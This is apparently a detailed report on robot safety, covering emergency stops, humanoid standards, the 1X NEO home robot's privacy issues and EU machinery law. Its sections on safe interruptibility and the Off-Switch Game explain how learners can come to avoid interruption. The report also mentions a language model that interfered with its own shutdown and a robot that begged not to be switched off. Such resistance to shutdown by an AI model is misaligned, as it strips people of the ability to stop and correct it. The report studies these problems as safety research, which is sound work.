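The red emergency stop button on an industrial arm usually has two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Current flows through both circuits while the arm is allowed to move. Pressing the button opens both contacts, which cuts power to the motors, and brakes clamp the joints. A broken wire, which is a common fault, also interrupts the current, so it stops the arm instead of disabling the button. If one contact sticks, the other still stops the arm, and a monitoring relay detects the mismatch and blocks a restart. The circuits do not depend on the robot's learned policy, so retraining cannot disable them.

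A safety-rated stop also needs a known failure rate. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades these parts from a to e. Level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. A dangerous failure means the arm would keep moving after somebody pressed the button. A million hours is 114 years for one robot, but 500 robots running day and night together reach it in 12 weeks, so a large fleet still needs regular tests. Engineers calculate these rates from data on switches, relays and processors, and nobody has comparable data for a neural network that changes every week.

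The last requirement is a defined stopping time. ISO 13855, which covers the positioning of protective sensors, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If the sensor and the arm together need half a second to bring the arm to rest, a person covers 0.8 m in that time, so the sensor has to detect them at least that far from the danger. If engineers measure the stopping time at a top speed that the policy cannot change, the figure stays valid after retraining, but not after they fit a heavier tool.

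### Why a walking robot needs power to stop safely

A two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep making small corrections, so it falls when switched off. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that some models weigh almost 200 pounds (about 90 kg). If a rigid pole 1.7 m tall toppled, its tip would hit the floor at √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s. A humanoid bends as it falls, so its head would probably land more slowly, but the robot could still crush someone.

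Makers of humanoid robots told Mint that they knew of no case in which one had killed or seriously hurt anyone. This is weak evidence of safety, because the makers are reporting on their own products and few humanoids have worked close to people. At one car-parts factory, for example, the humanoids work inside a Plexiglas cage.

The factory's robots come from Agility Robotics, an American company whose two-legged robot, Digit, moves goods in warehouses. Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World* describes an early safety measure that created a new danger. The company had added a safety controller outside the robot. If radio communication with the controller failed, the robot stopped, which is the right response for a fixed arm but made Digit fall over.

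Agility later added an onboard safety controller that can step in when the main software fails. It also added a category 1 stop. As Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* explains, this type of stop keeps the motors powered while the machine slows down, then cuts the power. A category 0 stop cuts power immediately, while a category 2 stop leaves it on even after the machine is still.

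Digit 5, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, looks for people and responds by moving away, standing still or sitting down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear When You Come* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which Digit 5 drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner. The founder of the German company Neura Robotics told Mint that its 80 kg humanoid tries to recover its balance and, if it cannot, collapses onto itself like an imploding building. The Californian company Dexmate uses a wheeled base, which holds the battery and electronics, instead of legs.

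| Response | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still and keep balancing | Fast, and the robot can hold on to its load | Fails if the battery, a joint or the balance software fails |
| Sit or kneel, then cut power | The robot has less height to fall from | Takes time, and someone may be underneath |
| Collapse inwards | May limit the harm when balance is already lost | Can still hurt a person within arm's reach |
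| Use a heavy wheeled base | Stays upright without power | Cannot use stairs |

A robot needs time to sit down, so it has to begin early. Suppose a robot 1.7 m tall takes two seconds to sit. A person walking towards it covers 3.2 m in that time, so the robot must start when the person is about 5 m away to keep them out of reach if it topples. It cannot see that far at a blind corner, and one answer is to put sensors in the building. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics on systems that extend Digit's awareness beyond its own sensors, and on a handheld pendant that lets a manager stop a robot. Digit 5 should ship in 2027. The promotional video shows that the robot can kneel when somebody appears, but repeated trials would be needed to show how often it does so in time.

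Sitting down can also fail. Like the backup controller in the Neural Simplex Architecture, it works only from within a recoverable region, and a robot halfway through a long stride with a heavy box may be outside that region. An update that teaches the robot to take longer strides to save time could therefore make the stop less reliable, even if the stop's software is unchanged. After each update, engineers should trigger the stop from the postures that the new policy produces, including the awkward ones.

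### ISO 25785-1 and the standards around it

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had no safety standard for industrial robots that must keep themselves balanced. According to its proposal for one, ISO 10218 covers industrial robots but not the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 covers service robots but not robots used in industry. ISO 3691-4, for driverless trucks, excludes machines that balance actively.

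The planned standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ZDNet Korea reports that the project won approval in May 2025 and that its organisers, as of February 2026, aimed to publish in about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries were taking part. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning consultation on the draft had begun. It still has to go through a wider vote, and its requirements may change.

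The draft covers legged and wheeled robots that could become unstable without power, in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. It leaves out household robots, robots whose speed and direction only an operator controls, and the hazards of carrying dangerous loads such as acids. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular uses. Germany's standards body, DIN, lists a project to adopt the first part as a European standard. Adoption could help manufacturers show that they comply with the EU's Machinery Regulation.

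A humanoid in a home comes closer to the scope of ISO 13482, a revision of which had reached its final draft by June 2026. For industrial robots, ISO (2025) published a new edition of ISO 10218-1 in February 2025. The scopes of both standards cover types of robot and their hazards, without singling out learned behaviour. The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 requires makers to prevent wrong autonomous decisions from causing unacceptable risk. This requirement applies equally to learned and programmed mistakes, but it does not specify how many trials a retrained policy needs.

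A maker can certify functions such as the stop and the speed limit without certifying the policy. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced such a certificate for a fenceless arm, under ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13849-1. Certifying these functions separately is sensible if they can keep people safe whatever the policy does. They may not be able to do that on a walking robot, because whether it can sit down safely depends partly on how the policy was moving it before the stop.

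Learning may get more attention later. According to ZDNet Korea, ISO has set up a working group on data sets for humanoid robots, and Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, expects it to discuss what data AI-based humanoids need to be safe and reliable. She adds that ISO reviews its standards at least every five years. A robot updated weekly would go through about 260 versions in five years.

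### When a stop costs the robot points

Training can make a robot harder to stop even if its stop button works perfectly. If engineers using RECAP recorded each stopped attempt as a failure, actions that tended to precede a stop would look worse, and the next policy would choose them less often. The robot might learn to move more carefully, as people want. It might also learn to work where nobody can reach the button. It could learn either behavior without any desire to survive, and either would raise its score.

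In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the University of Oxford treat an interruption as a period in which some other policy, such as "stand still", replaces the learner's own choices. A learner is safely interruptible if, despite the interruptions, it eventually learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it.

Whether this happens can depend on one term in the learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods of reinforcement learning. Both store a value Q(s, a), the total future score they expect after action a in situation s, and move it towards a target after each step:

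Q-learning: target = r + the highest Q available in the next situation

Sarsa: target = r + Q of the action actually taken in the next situation

where r is the score for the step just completed. (The full formulas also discount later rewards, which makes no difference to the example here.)

Suppose that a robot earns 10 points for delivering a cup and loses 1 point per step. It can go through the kitchen in two steps or around by the hall in four, so without interruptions it scores 8 points through the kitchen and 6 by the hall. But each time it is about to cross the kitchen, there is a four-in-five chance that a person there makes it wait at the door for one step. It waits four times on average, which reduces its average score through the kitchen to 4.

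| Method | Value of the kitchen route | Value of the hall route | Route it learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 8 | 6 | Kitchen |
| Sarsa | 4 | 6 | Hall |

When the robot reaches the kitchen door, Q-learning uses the value of crossing, even if the person has just made the robot wait. Sarsa uses the value of waiting, because that is what the robot did, and so it learns to avoid the only route where somebody can stop it. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that ordinary Sarsa is not. They fixed Sarsa by using the action the learner's own policy would have chosen without the intervention.

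The proof for Q-learning assumes a finite list of situations and actions, and a learner that keeps trying all of them. Interruptions may become more reliable over time, but they must leave the learner free enough to keep exploring. The proof does not cover a robot that sees through cameras, because such a robot never sees exactly the same image twice and uses a neural network instead of a table.

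The result also depends on how the software records a stop. If each stop at the kitchen door ends the attempt and counts as a failed crossing, even Q-learning will value the kitchen route at about 0 points and choose the hall. Choosing the right algorithm therefore does not help if the software records stops as a feature of the kitchen.

A more basic objection is that a stop often contains useful information. If a person stopped the robot because the kitchen floor was wet, the robot should learn to go around the kitchen. A safely interruptible learner would keep returning to it. The censored critic in *TORL-VLA* takes the opposite approach and learns from the takeover. Each approach is reasonable for a different kind of intervention. Engineers could exclude emergency stops from the score and let people mark bad actions separately, though the marking would be extra work for people.

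Safe interruptibility concerns only what a robot learns from being interrupted. A language model that controls a robot may already have learned about stop buttons from its training text. Palisade Research, which tests AI models, has reported that a language model controlling a physical robot interfered with its own shutdown.

### A machine that is unsure of its goal

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, explores giving the learner a reason to allow interruptions, instead of making it ignore them. The robot in the paper does not know how much an action is worth to a person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

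Suppose that the robot is about to carry hot soup past somebody. Its software assigns a 70% chance that this is worth 10 points to the person and a 30% chance that it is worth −20, because they are about to stand up. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 point on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows which case is true and stops the robot only in the bad one, waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. In general, with U as the unknown value of the action and E as the average over the robot's beliefs, the gain from waiting is

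E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is never negative, and it is zero if the robot is already certain whether the action is good or bad.

The argument assumes that the person makes the right decision. If they make the wrong one with probability e, waiting is worth 7 − 13e points, which is better than acting at once if they are wrong less than 46% of the time. But a robot that learns may become more confident. Once it assigns a 99% chance to the good case, acting at once is worth 9.7 points and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1e, so waiting is better only if the person is wrong less than about 2% of the time. If the robot's confidence is justified, ignoring a less reliable person may be the better choice. If its confidence comes from a faulty success check, the robot no longer has a reason to wait, even though someone needs to stop it.

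Ryan Carey made a related objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), giving examples in which a programmer's error in the robot's set of possible goals removes its incentive to obey a shutdown command. He argued for shutdown methods that rely on less being correct, such as one small module that engineers have verified. Agility's onboard safety controller is closer to this idea than to the Off-Switch Game. The game also assumes that one person's interests define U, but a home robot's owner may want the soup delivered while a guest wants the robot to stop.

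The Off-Switch Game does not apply to most of the policies described so far. RECAP, for example, trains a robot using a score that its designers fixed, and the robot does not estimate whether that score is what people want. The game is therefore an argument about how to design future systems, and gives no assurance about robots on sale now.

### The lawsuit against Figure AI

Stopping functions also depend on decisions inside the company that builds the robot. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid maker Figure AI, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns (Bloomberg Law, *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks*, 2025).

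Thubron reports in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?* that Gruendel claims the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one cut a quarter-inch (6 mm) gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. The law firm DDG summarises his further allegations that Figure removed a safety feature for the sake of appearance and had no formal system for recording incidents and near misses. He had recommended keeping a certified emergency stop, and his complaint also refers to the company ending its safety certification efforts. Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, a few days after his most detailed warnings.

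Figure replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and would show in court that his allegations were false. As of October 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a ruling or settlement, so the claims remain unproven.

If the refrigerator incident happened as Gruendel describes, a stop button would probably not have prevented it, because a blow like that is over before anyone can react. A button is more useful when the danger continues, such as when an arm is pinning someone against a wall. Even then, cutting the power may leave the arm where it is, so rescuers also need a way to release the joints.

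### Who is able to press the button

Posch (2026), in *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, recounts the 1981 death of Kenji Urada, a Japanese factory worker. His colleagues were there but did not know how to stop the robot. An emergency stop protects people only if someone is present, knows what to do and can reach the control.

If the stop button is on the robot, a frightened person may have to move towards the robot to press it. In March 2025, Agility Robotics listed emergency stops on both Digit's body and a wireless pendant, which is better than a button on the body alone. But if only the manager carries the pendant, a worker beside the robot still has to reach the button on its body. In a home, a wheelchair user may be unable to reach a button on a humanoid's back, and a voice command may fail for someone with a speech impairment. Automatic stops, such as Gemini's response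 to people nearby, can help when nobody reaches a button, but they rely on software that may stop the robot at the wrong time or fail to stop it.

People also need permission to stop a robot. A warehouse worker whose pay depends on output may hesitate to halt one that only might be dangerous, and a carer or a guest may not know whether they are allowed to. Employers can reduce this pressure by accepting needless stops and never disciplining anyone for them. They should also record every stop, since the maker can use the record to find out which update made people nervous, but they should not use it to measure workers' performance.

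Attachment can keep a person from switching off a robot even when they are free to do so. In *Do a Robot's Social Skills and Its Objection Discourage Interaction Partners from Switching the Robot Off?*, Aike Horstmann and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers to switch off a small humanoid. In some sessions, the robot was programmed to beg them not to. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on. Nobody was in danger during the experiment, so people might act faster in an emergency, but a household robot should not plead when someone reaches for the switch.

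## A learning robot in the home: 1X's NEO

NEO is a humanoid robot for household chores, made by 1X, an American company with Norwegian roots. 1X opened orders on 28 October 2025, at $20,000 or $499 a month. NEO raises a privacy problem as well as the question of who can reach the stop button, because it films the people around it and 1X uses such recordings to train later versions.

### What NEO does by itself

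1X advertises that NEO "works autonomously by default". In the launch statement, *NEO Home Robot*, Jang, Sleeper and Børnich (2025) promise that the robot will open doors for guests, fetch things and turn off lights from the first day. For a chore it doesn't know, the owner can book a session in Expert Mode, in which a 1X employee wearing a virtual reality headset sees through the robot's cameras and moves its body.

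Early owners will probably need these sessions often. Bernt Børnich, the company's founder and chief executive, acknowledged that remote operators would do most of the work at first, according to The Jerusalem Post. Fortune (2025) reports that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it in October 2025. Even with a person in control, it took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher (quoted in Daring Fireball, *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo*, 2025).

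In January, 1X (2026) announced a world model, trained on internet video and then on robot data, that is meant to let NEO attempt unfamiliar tasks without an expert. The model generates a short video of the task and converts it into movements. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report, describes demonstrations of ironing and watering plants, but adds that five seconds of movement took twelve seconds to compute and that pouring was still difficult. In July, Vargas (2026) wrote in *Home robots can already walk* that NEO had new touch-sensitive hands but still needed reliable autonomy.

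1X (2026) began full-scale production in April at a California factory that can build 10,000 robots a year. The first robots went to its research laboratory and to home testing within the company. As of early November 2026, there appears to be no public report or count of deliveries to customers, though SMARTmania expected some American buyers to receive their robots before the end of the year. 1X says it sold out its first year's production in five days. Under its *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), however, a pre-order reserves a place on a waiting list, and the $200 deposit is refundable until two weeks after 1X invites the customer to buy.

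### A light robot that can move fast

NEO weighs 30 kg, compared with 80 kg for Neura Robotics' humanoid. At a walking pace of 1.4 m/s, NEO carries about 29 joules of kinetic energy (½mv²) and the heavier robot carries about 78, so a collision with NEO should do less damage. Motors pull on tendons to move NEO's joints, and a soft lattice covers its body.

But 1X also lists a top running speed of 6.2 m/s, at which NEO would have about 580 joules of kinetic energy. It lists a hand speed of 8 m/s and a lifting capacity of 70 kg. Hardware this fast and strong is safe near people only if software limits how it moves, and a software update could change those limits.

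The main safety figure is a Head Injury Criterion (HIC) below 250. For a constant deceleration a, in multiples of gravity, that lasts T seconds,

HIC = T × a^2.5

so 250 corresponds to about 49 times gravity for 15 milliseconds. American crash-test rules allow 700 for an average-sized man, which makes 250 sound reassuring. The product page does not state which part of the robot hit the head, how fast it was moving or whether an outside laboratory measured the result. The HIC also does not cover a trapped arm, or a child whom the robot falls on. The pre-order terms add that published specifications are a general illustration and not a warranty.

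According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, Børnich has said that NEO cannot pick up very heavy, hot or sharp things. SMARTmania reports that 1X will also block cooking at first. These are sensible limits for a robot that is still learning. But if NEO enforces them by recognising objects, it has the same weakness as a robot constitution, because it may not recognise a knife under a tea towel as sharp. The product page does not explain how the limits work, or whether they still apply when an owner uses 1X's feature for steering NEO with a headset.

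Stern's trial is evidence from outside the company about how well NEO worked in late 2025, but it did not measure impact forces or how reliably the software enforces its limits.

### From one kitchen to every robot

Suppose a woman's NEO cannot load her dishwasher, so she books an expert for Tuesday afternoon. A friend is visiting with his young daughter, and a cleaner is working in the kitchen. The table shows what happens to the recording, as far as 1X's public statements allow. The labelling step is an assumption based on how companies usually prepare such data.

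| Step | Who consents | Who can see the recording | How long it lasts | Say for the visitor, child or cleaner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert loads the dishwasher | The owner books the session and admits the expert | A 1X employee in the United States | For the session | None, unless the owner asks them |
| 1X stores the video and movements | The owner, by not opting out | 1X does not specify which staff | No fixed period published | No procedure described |
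| People select and label useful parts | The same owner | Possibly staff or contractors | No fixed period published | No procedure described |
| 1X trains the shared model | The same owner | Whoever works with the training data | Its influence can outlast the video | No procedure described |
| 1X sends the new model to all robots | No separate consent described | Nobody receives the video itself | Until a later version replaces it | None |

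The owner has control over the first step because the expert cannot connect without her approval. Lights on the robot's head change colour during the session. SMARTmania reports that NEO may also send some sensor data to 1X's servers when it works alone, although the company says it does not store that data there.

The available documents are of little help with the second step. 1X's *Privacy Policy* (2025) lists contact details, payments and website activity, but not video or sound from a robot. It sets no retention period in days or months, only criteria such as how long the information stays relevant and the company's business interests. Buyers must later accept separate Terms of Sale, which may cover recordings.

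Owners can always opt out of sharing data for training, and 1X neither sells this data nor builds profiles from it, according to the company's FAQ, quoted in TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025). The company hopes owners will share because, as Børnich says in a quote published by DroneXL (2025), "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better". Sharing appears to be the default, which matters because many people never change a default. In TechRadar's informal poll of its followers, only 48 of 870 people said they were happy to let NEO train in their home.

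Labelling exposes recordings to more people. According to SMARTmania, in 2020 test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum cleaner photographed the homes of testers who had consented to the collection. Workers in Venezuela hired to label objects in the pictures shared some of them in closed social media groups, including one of a woman on a toilet, although this broke the companies' contracts.

The expert's session can serve as a demonstration in training, so the experts, like RECAP's operators, may be helping to replace themselves. If the woman opts out a month later, 1X can stop using her video and perhaps delete it, but the model has already learned from it. Kathleen McGee, a technology lawyer quoted by TechRadar, calls this "virtually impossible to completely unwind". 1X could retrain the model without the video, but doing so for every request would be expensive. It could also wait a few weeks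 after each session before training on it, so that people have time to object.

### People who never accepted the terms

The pre-order terms define "you" as the individual who places the order, but that person cannot consent for everyone else who might enter the home. A visitor can leave or ask the owner to switch NEO off, but a cleaner who objects may lose the job, and a small child cannot weigh the choice.

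Operator permission protects the owner from 1X, but the owner could still use NEO to watch a cleaner, a partner or a teenager, since owners can steer it from anywhere in the world. The robot therefore needs a visible recording light and a switch that anyone in the room can use, even when the owner is looking through the cameras.

Visitors also need a way to have recordings of them deleted. Searching the archive for a visitor's face would require 1X to build a face recognition system, which would make the privacy problem worse. Visitors could instead give the address and hour of their visit, if the company could confirm that they were there. 1X should also tell the owner about the request, because the same recordings show her home.

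Stored footage can reach people the household never meant to share it with. McGee warns that a subpoena, a search warrant or an intruder may expose data that users believe is private, and Børnich accepts that a security breach is always possible. Deleting recordings early is the best protection, because nobody can demand or steal deleted video.

### Blurred people and closed rooms

1X promises to blur people in the operator's view and to let owners mark areas that NEO must not enter, but accounts of both measures differ. According to Ynetnews' *NEO*, the robot blurs the faces of people who do not wish to appear, and owners can make rooms off limits while it is under remote control. According to SMARTmania, it blurs people and never enters the marked rooms, so it cannot clean a bathroom that is off limits. The difference over rooms matters because a robot that may enter a bedroom on its own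 could still film there.

Blurring depends on software that detects people, and no detector finds every person in every frame. If a visitor is in view for ten minutes at 30 frames a second, a detector that misses 1% of frames leaves 180 unblurred pictures of them. If NEO used the same detector to keep its distance from people, those it missed could also be at greater risk of injury. For example, NEO might fail to blur a child crouching under a table and also move too close to them.

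Yet removing people from stored video can make the robot less safe. Suppose NEO's arm hits the visiting girl. An investigator would want to know whether she ran towards the robot or had been standing still, which way she was looking, and whether the software had detected her. The investigator might learn only some of this from heavily blurred footage, and could learn none of it from footage the company had already deleted. To improve the detector, engineers also need clear pictures of the people it failed to recognise. If they train it on blurred figures instead, it may learn to detect the blur rather than the person.

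The live view involves a similar conflict, because an expert who sees only a grey shape may not notice that someone is about to stand up or is holding a hot drink. Blurring only the face would leave posture and hands visible, but the visitor's friends might still recognise him by his clothes.

These conflicts are easier to handle if different people get different versions of the recording. The expert could see a version with blurred faces, while the robot keeps a clear, encrypted copy for a day and then overwrites it. After a collision, the robot would lock the last few minutes so they aren't overwritten, and opening them could require both the company and an independent investigator. A log of distances, commands and contact forces would be enough to answer many questions without showing a face. To improve person detection, engineers could pay adults to act out difficult situations and use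 dummies or simulations in place of children.

### Learning without uploading the video

If NEO learned entirely on its own computer, the video would never have to leave the house. Some changes may need little data, as Google claims for its on-device VLA. But 10,000 homes would then have 10,000 different policies, and each policy would need its own trials before a statistical gate could accept an update. The maker also could not inspect the results without asking for data from the home.

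Federated learning keeps the video local and still produces one shared model. The company sends its current model w to the robots. Robot i trains its copy on nᵢ local examples and returns only the change in the model's numbers, Δᵢ. With n examples in total, the server combines the changes:

new w = old w + Σ (nᵢ/n) × Δᵢ

*FedVLA* (2025) tested a version of this method in simulation and on real robots, and reported success rates comparable to those from training on pooled data. The method therefore looks feasible for robot policies, though success rates do not measure how much private information the changes reveal.

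They can reveal a surprising amount. In a simple first layer, a unit multiplies the brightness x of each pixel by a weight and adds a number called a bias. After one training step on one image, the changes are

change in weight = −η × g × x

change in bias = −η × g

where η is the size of the step and g is the error signal. Dividing the first by the second gives x. If the bias moved by 0.02 and the weight by 0.01, the pixel's brightness was 0.5, and repeating this for every weight recovers the whole picture. Real robot models are more complicated, and a change that combines thousands of frames is much harder to invert. But Zhu, Liu and Han showed in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019) that an attacker can also recover images from deeper networks, by searching for an image that would have produced the same change.

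Secure aggregation hides each household's change from the server. In the simplest version, two robots agree on a random number, which one adds to its change and the other subtracts from its own. The numbers cancel in the sum, so the server can compute the total but not either change. Engineers can also cap the size of each household's change and add noise to the total, which limits what anyone can infer about one home. However, the noise can make the system less fair, because it can obscure what the robot learned in the few homes with a wheelchair or a hospital bed.

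Secure aggregation also makes faults harder to trace because it hides each robot's changes. If a dirty camera makes one robot count dropped cups as successes, the company cannot find and remove that robot's contribution. Luo and colleagues want makers to record the link between updates and data, but secure aggregation is designed to hide part of it.

Neither method would stop the expert outside the home from watching the woman's kitchen live. Wherever the training happens, this will continue as long as NEO learns new chores from a person who sees through its cameras. The launch statement and product page do not mention federated learning.

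### The households that receive the update

Jang and colleagues promise new abilities with every software update. They do not mention what tests an update must pass, or whether an owner can delay it or go back to the previous version. A family that opts out of sharing its data may still receive a model trained on data from other people's homes.

NEO may learn in kitchens unlike those where it later works. Its first buyers live in the United States and can afford $20,000, so it may practise less in small, crowded flats. Swinging a plate quickly into a dishwasher may be safe in a large kitchen but dangerous in one where a toddler is standing beside the dishwasher.

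A shared update also spreads a rare fault quickly. Suppose a new version makes one dangerous movement in every 10,000 hours of work. If 10,000 robots each work two hours a day, they will make two such movements a day on average. Testing the update first on 100 robots for a week gives only 1,400 hours of work and about a 13% chance of seeing the fault. A staged release is still worthwhile because it catches common faults before they reach everyone. Because it can miss rare ones, families also need to be able to refuse an update, keep an older version that still receives security fixes, and find out when another household has reported an accident.

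## European law on machines that change after sale

A company that sends a new model to robots it has already sold decides how to test that model, unless the law restricts its choice. In the European Union, three laws affect this decision and who pays if the model hurts someone.

- The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, sets the safety requirements that a machine must meet before anyone sells it or puts it to use.
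- The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for AI systems that could endanger people. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has changed how it applies to machinery.
- The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a claim against manufacturers.

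| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 9 December 2026 | Deadline for member states to adopt the Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after this date |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces a directive from 2006 |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties begin for high-risk uses such as managing workers |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties begin for AI in many regulated products, and matching duties for machinery must apply by now |

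### Which learned parts need an outside assessment

Most manufacturers may assess their own machines, sign a declaration and attach the CE mark. For some categories, the Machinery Regulation requires assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. These categories include safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". They also include machines with such a system built in, but the notified body assesses only that system.

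The learned part must perform a safety function, meaning that it reduces a risk and its failure could increase that risk. A detector that stops an arm when someone comes near does this. A policy that packs boxes normally doesn't, even though it controls every movement, so a manufacturer could retrain it with a method like RECAP and assess the result itself.

The regulation does not define "self-evolving". The law firm Gowling WLG (2026), in *UK Machinery Legislation*, reads the rule as covering any machine learning used for a safety function. The wording seems narrower, because a detector that engineers train once and freeze does not evolve. Nguyen and colleagues use a stricter technical definition, under which the robot must change lastingly through experience and must be able to start that change itself. A detector that the manufacturer retrains at its headquarters might fail the second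 condition, although the word "partially" could still bring it under the law.

The table shows why the definition matters. It assumes the narrow reading, on which a frozen detector is not self-evolving.

| Learned part | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Self-evolving person detector, sold separately or built in | A notified body |
| Frozen person detector, sold separately | The manufacturer, if it follows harmonised standards that cover every relevant requirement; otherwise a notified body |
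| Frozen person detector, built into an arm by the arm's manufacturer | Apparently the manufacturer alone |
| Policy with no safety function | The manufacturer alone |

The third row follows from how the regulation is worded. The regulation lists devices that detect people, but it defines a safety component as something a company places on the market independently. The list adds a separate entry for built-in systems only if they are self-evolving. The same camera and network could therefore need an outside assessment when sold separately but not when built into a robot arm. Gowling WLG's reading would avoid this odd result, and the courts may eventually prefer it.

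A notified body does not necessarily examine every update. It can examine one representative design, in which case the manufacturer has to report changes that may affect compliance. Or it can approve and audit the manufacturer's whole system for design and testing. The second route suits a company that updates its robots often, but the protection then depends on how good the company's own tests are.

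### Limits on learning, and the records a machine must keep

The Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to assess the hazards they can foresee from a machine's intended evolution. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. Neither the machine's learning nor an operator may change the settings of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard.

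These rules work like a safety filter, which lets the policy learn freely within fixed limits. They suit an arm on a bench, because an engineer can define its movement space as a box. A home humanoid is harder to limit, because a manufacturer could define its task as "household chores" and its space as the whole home, which would exclude very little.

Some of the general requirements also suit learning robots. An emergency stop must not create additional risks and may trigger protective movements, which allows a humanoid to sit down before it loses power. Manufacturers should also avoid designs that make someone concentrate on monitoring for long periods, which counts against relying on an operator's sustained attention as the main safeguard.

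The machine must be able to identify its installed safety software at any time and collect evidence of changes to it. Two kinds of record are compulsory:

- Every machine to which the rule applies must allow a log of interventions and of each version of its safety software, kept for five years after the upload.
- A self-evolving machine must also record data on the decisions of its software-based safety systems, kept for one year.

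The logs can show which version was running but not why the manufacturer thought it was safe. That explanation has to come from the technical documentation, which the manufacturer keeps for at least ten years. An authority can demand the logs if it gives reasons, but the regulation gives an injured person no such right. It states that the logs exist "exclusively" to demonstrate compliance.

### When an update counts as a substantial modification

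Anyone who substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties, including a new assessment. (There is an exception for private owners who modify their own machines for their own use.) A change counts only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. Someone makes it after the machine has been sold or put to use, by physical or digital means.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
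3. It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
4. It calls for new guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

The owner who fitted a gripper 0.15 m longer than the length set in the safety filter made an unplanned change that let the arm come dangerously close to people. But the remedy was to correct that one setting, which is not clearly a new protective device, so the change may not qualify as a substantial modification.

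The second condition matters more for learning robots. If the manufacturer plans its updates, they are not substantial modifications, even if they make the machine much worse. The duty to assess foreseeable evolution partly makes up for this, but nobody can test a network that engineers have not yet trained.

### What the Omnibus changed

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the law covering that product requires an outside assessment. Manufacturers of self-evolving detectors would have had to satisfy both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's detailed rules on matters such as training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

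The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of this overlap. It moved machinery to a list of products governed mainly by their own sector's law, so the AI Act's detailed duties no longer apply to these systems directly. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation. The requirements must also reflect the AI Act's rules on quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028.

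Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* criticises the interval as a "two-year limbo", arguing that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific duties. Its example is a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record of why. The article is right about training data and bias, because no rule written for AI obliges a manufacturer during the interval to check that its detector has learned from enough pictures of wheelchair users. But the regulation will already require logs and an outside assessment for self-evolving safety systems. The delay is also shorter than "two-year limbo" suggests, because the Omnibus postponed the AI Act's duties for such products by one year from the original date of August 2027.

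The Omnibus also rewrote the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is meant to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people or property. According to an introductory passage, systems meant only for automation, convenience or better performance do not perform a safety function. A learned policy is meant for automation, but it could still qualify under the second half of the definition because its failure can break someone's wrist. Even then, it would be high-risk only if the machine needed an outside assessment, which an ordinary policy does not trigger.

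The change in how the AI Act treats machinery did not affect the Act's separate list of high-risk uses. If a warehouse robot's software also rates the performance of the people around it, the employer and the supplier may have duties under the Act from December 2027.

### Missing standards

The law sets goals, such as preventing hazardous situations, and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. These are European standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal. If a manufacturer follows one, its product is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers.

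The Machinery Regulation has no such standards for AI yet, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* by Eurogip, a French organisation concerned with workplace risks. The Omnibus lets manufacturers rely on the AI Act's standards in the meantime, but those are incomplete too. The Omnibus itself cites delays to them as a reason for postponing the AI Act's duties.

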